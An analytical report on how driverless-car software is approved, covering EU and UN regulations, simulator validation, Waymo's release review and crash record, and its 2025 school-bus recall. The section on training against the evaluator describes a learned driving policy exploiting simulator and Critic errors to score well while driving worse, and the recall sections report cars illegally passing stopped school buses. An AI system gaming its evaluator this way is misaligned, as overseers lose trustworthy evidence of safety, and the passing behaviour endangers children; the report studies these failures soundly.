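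The limit on deaths is the closest thing to an overall risk threshold, and no manufacturer could demonstrate compliance with it by driving before approval. By the rule of three, showing compliance at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, which is more than two years of driving day and night for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles. The EU's small-series scheme also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of one driverless type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

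Under the regulation, manufacturers must show that the system is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so better motorway driving cannot compensate for more collisions with cyclists. The result still depends on which scenarios the manufacturer includes. The scenarios must cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and the tested values should go beyond those already in databases. A list of van behaviours limited to gentle acceleration and braking, like the one in the 2020 experiment, would be hard to defend under that rule.

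The 2026 regulation amends the 2022 one and prepares for unlimited production of cars with automated valet parking. It caps their speed at 30 km/h in that mode and requires them to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. It leaves the rules on toolchains unchanged.

### Updates and monitoring after approval

Manufacturers need a certified process for software updates and an identifier for the approved software. If an update changes a function that the regulation covers, the identifier must change too. The regulation does not specify how many simulations or physical tests the manufacturer must repeat. For a policy that keeps learning, the manufacturer must also document how it processes the data.

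Manufacturers must immediately report collisions that injure someone badly enough to need medical help, set off an airbag or cause damage above a certain level. They must report some other problems within a month, such as a car failing to reach a safe stop when it needed to. Each year, they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. If a simulator predicted 2 serious cut-in conflicts per million kilometres and the cars experience 10, the discrepancy is evidence against the simulation toolchain as well as the car.

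The vehicle has to record each emergency manoeuvre, fallback stop and abandoned lane change, and the software version. A company could use these records to calculate how often each version fell back, but the regulation sets no limit on that frequency. Its list of events for the yearly report does not expressly include successful stops.

### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in early December 2026. A UN vehicle forum adopted it in June, and UN News (2026) said it was expected to take effect in about a month. However, the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the text a draft, provisionally numbered 185, and gives member countries of a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period,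 in late January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the UN working party, who also expected it to take effect in January.

A parallel global regulation is meant for countries such as the United States that use other certification systems. NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position.

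Both texts depend less on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the global version sets no single performance threshold.

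The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News. In a safety case for a gate, a manufacturer might claim that the gate blocks dangerous merges, present simulated and physical tests as evidence, and argue that the simulated drivers behave enough like real ones. The authority then has to decide whether the argument is sound.

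According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Vehicles must support software updates, and manufacturers must monitor performance after release and report significant safety events.

The UN's requirements for simulators resemble the EU's. The simulator company rFpro explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers must document their toolchains' limits and numerical errors, and account for any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro has a commercial interest in greater demand for simulation, but its summary is consistent with an official proposal from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The proposal would add a paragraph to the global regulation that requires manufacturers to document each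 toolchain's scope and limitations.

The UN rules may differ most from the EU rules in the tests that an authority uses to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The EU regulation requires a set of physical tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance for the UN regulation that would allow virtual confirmatory tests if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal. An authority that used the manufacturer's toolchain could repeat the manufacturer's errors. If the simulated brakes are too strong, both sets of tests will wrongly show that the vehicle can handle the same dangerous cut-in.

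Regulators are also discussing virtual alternatives to physical tests in other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open questions at a workshop on the subject included how to qualify authorities and testing bodies, what levels of credibility to require and how large the safety margins should be. The working group on automated driving was due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the GlobalAutoRegs copy of the agenda lists the regulations and their guidance document.

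### A realism score of 99.7%

The EU regulation lets manufacturers decide how closely simulated and real results must agree, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. Waabi, a developer of self-driving lorries, reports that its simulator is 99.7% realistic by its own measure. The company recreates real drives in the simulator and compares the simulated lorry's path with the real one's. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, has illustrated the score with a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second, where the simulated lorry is about 10 centimetres from the real lorry's position after one second.

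Paired runs are a strong test because the same software faces the same situation twice. An error of 10 centimetres is also small compared with the gaps in most merges. But if the score measures error as a share of the distance travelled, as Urtasun's example suggests, it is lenient at high speed. Suppose the real lorry brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the simulated one does not brake at all. After one second they are 3 metres apart, but the score is still 90%. If this happens in one second out of 100 and the other 99 score 99.8%, the average is 99.7%.

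Comparing outcomes instead of positions does not solve the problem when collisions are rare. If the real vehicle would collide in 20 of 10,000 paired runs, a simulator could miss all 20 collisions, predict 10 that would not happen, and still match the real outcome in 99.7% of runs. A gate that relied on this simulator would let through all 20 dangerous runs and reject 10 safe ones.

### From recorded scenes to closed-loop driving

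Many developers test policies on recorded scenes before closed-loop simulation because it is cheaper. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, examined how well these offline scores predict closed-loop results. They measured driving models' prediction errors on recorded data, then counted collisions, traffic violations and other problems when the models drove in simulation. The correlation was even weaker than earlier studies had found.

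Small errors compound in closed-loop driving but not on recorded scenes. A policy that steers slightly too far left can end up in a position that was not in its training data.

Aich and colleagues then tried a measure that accounts for the model's uncertainty, since errors in unfamiliar situations are more likely to cause trouble later. It improved the correlation by more than 13% over earlier offline measures, and the gain was larger in their real-world tests.

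The second version of NAVSIM, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used to test their self-revising model, addresses compounding errors more directly. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Before the test, software generates artificial camera views from positions near the recorded car, with different headings and speeds. The policy plans a path from the original scene and then from these altered ones. The score gives more weight to altered scenes that start close to where the first path would have taken the car. This way, the test can show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes without simulating the whole drive step by step.

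The resulting scores matched closed-loop simulation with an $R^2$ of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier method based on recorded scenes. They therefore account for 80% of the variance in closed-loop results between policies, but the remaining errors are still fairly large. If closed-loop scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the predictions have a root-mean-square error of about 4.5 points. The comparison was also with another simulator, not with driving on real roads.

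Such figures depend on how much the policies differ. A benchmark usually includes both weak and good policies, which are easier to rank than the much more similar versions a company compares before a release. If the standard deviation of the predicted scores falls to a quarter of its value and the prediction errors stay the same size, $R^2$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

A gate with a fixed crash-rate threshold can approve a policy that exceeds the threshold in reality, even if simulated and real crash rates are perfectly correlated. Suppose three policies crash 2, 4 and 8 times per 10,000 merges in reality, but a simulator with unusually cooperative drivers gives rates of 1, 2 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, but a gate that applies a threshold of 3 to the simulated rates approves the second policy, whose real rate is 4.

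A more relevant test would separately measure how well the simulator matches the real vehicle's behavior in situations where that vehicle collides or nearly does. Engineers could stage these situations on a track with soft dummies and check whether the simulator predicts the same outcomes. They would need many of them, because a simulator that correctly predicted all of 20 independent staged collisions could still miss up to 14% of collisions of that kind, at 95% confidence.

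## How Waymo approves new driving software

Waymo's own staff judge the simulated evidence for new software before it goes into the company's driverless taxis, whereas under the European rules a public authority judges a manufacturer's evidence. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the review covers safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new types of vehicle. Waymo trains its software partly by reinforcement learning, so the review is a working example of a release check for a learned policy.

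### Two learning loops

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described three systems. The Driver proposes the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic grades the driving. All three start as adaptations of one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. These adaptations are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce what they do.

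The inner learning loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver acts, the Simulator works out what happens next, and reinforcement learning adjusts the Driver according to rewards and penalties. The outer loop starts on the road:

1. The Critic searches the fleet's driving records for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the Driver on them.
3. The improved Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
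4. Waymo deploys the new version only if its safety framework, a set of review methods and decision rules, finds no unreasonable risk.

If a car cut in too closely ahead of a van, for example, the generated alternative might be to wait two seconds longer, but nobody observed what the van's driver would have done in that time.

The fourth step is the release check. While the car is driving, a separate "validation layer" also checks every path the Driver proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests the path against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither description covers what the car does after a rejection or how often rejections happen.

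### Twelve criteria and no published thresholds

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses an industry standard's definition of unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Nobody can calculate that directly, so Waymo breaks it down into acceptance criteria, each with a target. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria.

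| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Main form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Risk estimates, share of analyses completed |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be | Risk ratings |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements | Tests passed, risk ratings for the rest |
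| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start | Scores against a model of a human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Rates against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Rates against targets |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Test scores and rates, review of selected events |
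| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Qualitative judgement informed by other criteria |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injuries | Coverage and test results, qualitative judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome | Share of bugs resolved |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Risk ratings, number of open issues |
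| Field safety | Problems that appear in service | Continuous monitoring |

Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk and impeded progress are the most clearly quantitative measures of driving, and much of the rules-of-the-road criterion is numerical too. Several other criteria produce numbers, but these measure how much work the company has finished, and engineers can complete every planned analysis and still overlook a hazard.

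Predicted collision risk depends most directly on counterfactual evaluation. Waymo estimates this risk from real collisions and simulated ones, including replays like those of Schwall and colleagues. The data come from both the candidate version and older versions that Waymo considers similar enough to be informative. Waymo also measures impeded progress because software could keep its collision rate low by stopping too often.

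Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on the measures. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo evaluates but not how strict its targets are.

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to choose targets that suit the candidate's results.

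No formula combines the twelve results. One failed indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. Some flexibility is reasonable, because if each of twelve independent criteria wrongly failed a good candidate 5% of the time, requiring twelve passes would reject 46% of good candidates. But relying on judgement also lets a company explain away an inconvenient result when it is under pressure to release, and without published targets, outsiders cannot tell when that has happened.

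The Board can approve software with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, capping the total mileage or allowing more miles in some cities than in others. A mileage cap limits the harm from an undetected fault, but it also reduces the chance of discovering the fault. If a fault causes one serious crash per million miles on average, there is about a 10% chance that it will cause one in the first 100,000 miles.

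If the Board refuses an update, the natural fallback is the version already in service. If it refuses a new city, the cars stay out. Waymo can also suspend all or part of the service if monitoring reveals a problem after release.

A separate team documents and challenges the review process in the safety case, and another reviewer checks that work for bias. All of these people work for Waymo.

### Choosing the conflicts

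*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gave an early public account of the collision-avoidance tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains them in detail, using the launch of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix as an example. The tests cover urgent conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light, but not sensor failures or conflicts that Waymo's own car causes.

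Engineers first list combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and remove those that cannot lead to a conflict or that the service will not encounter. They compare the list with crash databases, videos of near misses and recordings from Waymo's cars. For San Francisco, they began with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for differences between the two places. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so they added cases in which someone suddenly leaves a crowd and steps into the road. They also added a scenario in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

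Most scenarios use sensor recordings from a closed track. Drivers perform each manoeuvre with a safe gap to another vehicle, and engineers then change that vehicle's position or speed in simulation to create a conflict. If a scene would be too dangerous or impractical to stage, engineers simulate all of it.

Scenarios that every competent driver can handle, or that nobody could, do not help to compare the software with a human. Kusano and colleagues therefore test their selection of scenarios by giving their model of a human driver several response times. If the slower versions of the model do not fail significantly more often in a group of scenarios, the engineers add more scenarios to that group. For example, if one version fails in 4 of 20 scenarios and a slower one fails in 6, the difference could easily be chance, but 40 and 60 failures in 200 scenarios would be a clear difference.

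The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To check its coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 events from road testing in which a human operator took over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have crashed. The set did not cover 106 of these events (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway unexpectedly. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but the gaps show that even a carefully built set can be incomplete after years of testing.

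Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator passes if it predicts at least as many collisions as occur on the track and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. The first condition applies to totals, so a simulator that misses two real collisions but predicts three that don't happen would meet it. The track comparison also needs soft targets that a car can hit safely, such as dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. It therefore provides little direct evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios.

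### An attentive driver with the same approach speed

Waymo compares its software with a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,(t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{onset}}).$$

The surprising event starts to show at $t_{\text{onset}}$ and is clear by $t_{\text{end}}$. The model responds sooner to a pedestrian who jumps into the road than to a car that gradually drifts out of its lane. Waymo estimates $a$ and $b$ from recordings of people in crashes and near misses.

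According to Scanlon and colleagues, the model then brakes with a deceleration that rises by 30 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared. The software simulates braking in a straight line, while swerving left and while swerving right, then counts only the best result. A person would have to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out.

The value of $a$ works as a threshold, because a lower value makes the reference driver respond faster and so harder to match. At 30 mph, the reference driver needs 12.6 metres to stop once it starts braking. With a response time of 1 second, it stops within 26 metres and just avoids a pedestrian who steps out 26 metres ahead. With a response time of 1.2 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph. Waymo uses a lower $a$ for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

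NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, so it starts at the speed and position set by Waymo's software. This isolates the emergency response, but careless driving beforehand puts the software and the benchmark at the same disadvantage. If the software approaches a row of parked cars too fast, both may hit a child who runs out, and they would then get the same result in the test.

The NIEON benchmark can also change with the software. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked early and hard where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, but only one more relative to NIEON, because the change had also affected when NIEON began to respond. Waymo made no further changes because it regarded the new behaviour as more cautious and the group still passed. This may have been right, but a benchmark that did not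 depend on the new release would have shown the increase in collisions more clearly.

### What counts as passing

The tests count collisions and serious-injury events separately. A simulated collision is a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The collision count excludes collisions in which Waymo's car is stationary or is struck only in the rear. The tests do not estimate whether the car's emergency braking would cause a further collision with someone else.

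In the 2022 account, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of the 35 groups, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In their 2025 version, Favarò and colleagues refer to minimum scores that differ between groups. Separate groups prevent good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists, but results can still offset each other within a group. Suppose that in a group of 300 scenarios, only the software collides in 10, only NIEON collides in 15, and both collide in 30. The software passes with 40 collisions to NIEON's 45, although an attentive driver would have avoided 10 of the software's 40.

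A narrow pass can also depend on small variations in the simulation. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, a group's collision score varied by up to 1.5% of its scenarios in 95% of comparisons. In a group of 300 scenarios, 1.5% is 4 or 5 collisions.

The software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed on both measures. The result cannot be converted into a crash rate because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. A rare conflict with a tram can count as much as an everyday conflict with a car leaving a driveway.

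### Fatal crashes with a different driver

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues examined what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving in past fatal crashes. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and removed those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads the service did not use, which left 72. They then replaced one driver at a time with the software, which gave 91 simulations.

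| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responded to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another driver hit the simulated car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of all 20 simulated crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

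The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Many of the original drivers had sped, run red lights or failed to yield. Software that obeys traffic law will not repeat those mistakes, so a simple rule-based planner might also have done well. The sample also contains only situations in which human driving ended in a death, so it leaves out those that people handle easily and software might not.

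The responder cases are more informative. In 20 of the 39, the software avoided the crash through ordinary driving, for example by slowing early for a car that seemed unlikely to stop. Another 16 required hard braking or steering, and Scanlon and colleagues later used these to compare the software with NIEON. The software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But in all six cases where at least one of them crashed, the software had the lower estimated injury risk, mainly because it responded earlier. All six involved a vehicle turning left across the software's path, so they provide little evidence about other conflicts. The comparison appeared as a conference paper in 2026, but Waymo's own version dates from 2022 and reuses the software's 2021 results, so it does not describe Waymo's current software.

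### The record of 270 million miles

In September 2026, Waymo compared its crash record with human benchmarks in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The record covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The crash data come from reports to the American regulator (Waymo, 2025). The benchmarks are human crash rates on surface streets. They include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are an easier standard than NIEON.

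The table's figures are back-calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo reports. The last column gives the 95% range from chance variation in Waymo's own crash count.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployment | About 435 | About 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
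| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

This is strong evidence that the deployed software has crashed much less often than human drivers would have. Chance cannot explain reductions this large. The ranges do not include errors in the benchmarks, which have to account for unreported crashes and differences in roads. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to rural roads or motorways.

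Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence about its approval process than about the software it approved. Two companies could have identical crash records even if one developed only safe versions and approved them without checking, while the other developed an unsafe version half the time and rejected every one. The versions Waymo rejected never drove passengers, so the record can't show whether they would have crashed more often or how many of them were good.

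Even a false acceptance could be hard to detect. Waymo's fleet averages about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. If an approved version had twice that rate and drove 5 million miles, it would have about 7 injury crashes instead of 3 or 4. A normal version has a 6% chance of having 7 or more over the same distance, and the fleet's overall reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%. A fault that has not yet injured anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus, would not affect these figures.

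Waymo could provide better evidence about its approval process by publishing how many software versions it rejected and why, and how each approved version's predicted crash rate compared with its actual crash rate on the road. It could also insert known faults into test versions and report how many were caught in review.

### Training against the evaluator

The Simulator and Critic help train the Driver and later help test it. This is a problem even if both are usually accurate, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour whose score is too high.

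Suppose simulated van drivers always brake when a car cuts in closely, but some real ones do not. A policy that was not trained in this simulator might cut in occasionally, and testing it there would miss the danger. Training in the simulator teaches a policy to cut in at every opportunity, because doing so saves time and never causes a simulated crash, so its score rises as its real driving gets worse. When engineers test it in the same simulator, the van drivers brake again and the policy passes.

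A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let a policy's score be

$$S = Q + E,$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the evaluator's error. Assume that both vary independently between policies, with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If engineers choose the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies, its score will average about 4.6 but its true quality only about 2.3. A second test with the same evaluator repeats the error and gives 4.6 again. An evaluator with unrelated errors would give 2.3 on average. With a threshold of 4, the first evaluator would usually approve the policy and the second usually would not.

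Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, study the training side of this problem. Their method improves a finished driving model with two signals. For each situation the car encounters in the CARLA simulator, the software scores a group of candidate paths in short counterfactual simulations, based on progress, safety and traffic rules. It then converts each score $R_g$ into a training reward,

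$$\tilde A_g = \frac{R_g - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Three paths with scores of 8, 6 and 4 receive rewards of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

These rewards are plentiful because the software can score paths that the car never follows. They are also biased because the short simulations do not reproduce how traffic responds. CRAFT therefore adds a correction based on collisions and traffic violations when the car drives in CARLA. The correction should approximate $A - \tilde A$, where $A$ is the true advantage of a path.

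For one driving model, SparseDriveV2, the results were:

| Training | Driving score | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4 | 45.5% |
| With a term that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour | 66.5 | 46.4% |
| With counterfactual rewards as well | 68.4 | 48.2% |
| With correction from actual events as well | 71.1 | 50.5% |

The counterfactual rewards helped, and the correction helped more. But when Chen and colleagues increased the training data, the method that relied only on counterfactual scores began to do worse, and only CRAFT kept improving. They suggest that bias in those scores may become the main obstacle late in training.

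The improvements also shrank on unfamiliar tests. Training on scenarios from the Bench2Drive benchmark raised the driving score by 4.7 points on that benchmark but by only 2.2 on another, where the success rate did not improve. A model trained on a third set of scenarios gained 2.1 points there and 0.6 on Bench2Drive. A release check that used only the training scenarios would have overestimated the policy's improvement.

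An overall score can also hide a decline in one skill. In two of the three driving models that Chen and colleagues tested, success at merging fell after CRAFT training even though the overall success rate rose. The declines were small and could be due to chance, but they illustrate why Waymo sets separate passing scores for different kinds of conflict.

CRAFT shows that a policy can improve for a while on counterfactual rewards and then get worse with more of the same training, which is a reason not to trust the same scores as a final test. It does not show that Waymo's release check has this weakness. Chen and colleagues did not study a release check, and the "real" events that corrected their rewards also came from a simulator.

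### Evidence from outside the foundation model

Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the Driver derive from the same foundation model, so they may share blind spots, much as a driving model that reviews its own plans tends to repeat its mistakes. They could share them even if Waymo never used the Critic for training.

The strongest reply is that the release decision also uses evidence that does not depend on the Critic. NIEON's response times come from recordings of people, and the human crash benchmarks come from crash data. Many scenarios in the 2022 collision-avoidance tests used real sensor recordings and movements that engineers chose, so they did not rely on a learned model to generate the other road user's mistake.

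Kusano and colleagues note that engineers can also use those tests during development, to assess individual software changes before there is a release candidate. Keeping the same scenarios makes releases easier to compare, but engineers who keep whatever changes raise the score will gradually fit the software to those scenarios, even without reinforcement learning.

As a second safeguard, Waymo's model supplements its internal codes, which people cannot read, with explicit descriptions of objects, their properties and the road. The company calls these descriptions *structured representations*. Ordinary software can use them to calculate whether the car's path overlaps a pedestrian's position, so detecting a collision does not depend on the Critic's judgement. This works best in simulation, where the software has the true position of every pedestrian it created. In a real car, the descriptions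 come from a learned perception system, which can miss a pedestrian.

The onboard validation layer may share this weakness. Waymo calls it independent, but the foundation model is designed to supply "signals for trajectory validation". The layer is also AI-based and uses techniques from reinforcement learning. Waymo has not published how often the layer and the Driver make the same mistake, which would be the most useful measure of the layer's independence.

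Driving on real roads provides evidence that neither the Simulator nor the Critic can distort, at least when someone reports a crash. Waymo argues that simulation cannot replace driverless miles, because simulations may make some situations easier than they are in reality. But Waymo gets most of this evidence about a new version after approving it.

Waymo could get some early evidence of how its software handles unfamiliar events by holding new road events back from training and development until the next release check. The 106 events missing from its scenario set in 2022 would have made a good test before engineers added them.

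## Waymo's school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The fault came with a software release that the company had already deployed in its driverless service. Waymo knows of no collisions caused by the fault.

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

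### From the August release to the recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the faulty release to 20 August 2025 and its wide deployment to mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car on a side street stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. The road-safety regulator NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), says that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

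Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fix by the time Waymo filed the report on 10 December.

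The Austin school district has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), its lawyers listed 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so those five violations do not prove that it failed.

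Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of the 19 Austin violations are therefore missing from its count. Those violations may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have received citations for them yet.

### Making way for the bus

Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. For example, the car should move if it is in the way of a city bus that is trying to pull out. These features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

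The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The fix prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over making way.

This repair should work even if the prediction is wrong, because the car waits regardless. It does not help if the software fails to recognise that the lights are flashing.

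The fault came from two parts interacting, which makes it easy to miss in testing. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, and the features for making way had not caused the problem before. To catch it, engineers would have had to test both together in a scene where the car could seem to be blocking a stopped school bus.

### Why a collision count would miss it

Suppose a gate like Hart and Knoll's checks a car that is about to pass a stopped school bus. The car passes the bus without hitting anything in all 12 simulated worlds, so the gate allows the maneuver even at its strictest threshold.

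Adding children to the simulation is of limited help because collisions may still be too rare to appear. To use invented figures, suppose a child steps out in 1 pass in 100, and the car fails to stop in time in 1 of every 50 such cases. The car would then hit a child once in 5,000 passes, and a test with 250 passes would have a 95% chance of showing no collision. Waymo's recall report makes a similar point in the company's favour, stating that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

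A check that also rewards progress can give a higher score to illegally passing a stopped school bus than to waiting for it. Under AutoAgent0's scoring formula, a car that waits for the bus scores 0.58, while one that passes at 5 metres per second, keeps to its lane and has no near miss scores 1.

The remedy is to fail any test in which the car moves past a bus with its stop arm out, whether or not a child appears. All 12 worlds then count as failures.

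Waymo's release review includes a separate criterion for traffic law, so reliance on collision counts cannot be the whole explanation. But that criterion uses scores and rates, and the cars can score well on these despite rare violations. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If 3 of 3,000 weekly encounters involved a violation, the cars would obey the law in 99.9% of them, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing no violations.

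The target may also have been too lenient. Waymo believed the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers are a low standard here, since Austin has issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, an assistant chief of the school district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

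Waymo's cars may not have met even that standard. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with a rate of roughly 1% for other cars, which makes Waymo's rate per car about 12 times as high. But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's estimates for the whole Waymo fleet imply about 1,000 miles per car per week. If a private car covers 250, Waymo's rate per mile is about three times as high.

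The Austin police also found that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again. Citing one Waymo car has no such effect, because every car runs the same software and will repeat the mistake until the company changes that software. If a release check wrongly accepts a faulty version, thousands of cars will therefore have the same fault.

### Violations after the fix

In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. More violations followed, the most recent on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin.

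*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the accident investigator NTSB, gives details of the January case. The car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

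On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a *recall query*, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

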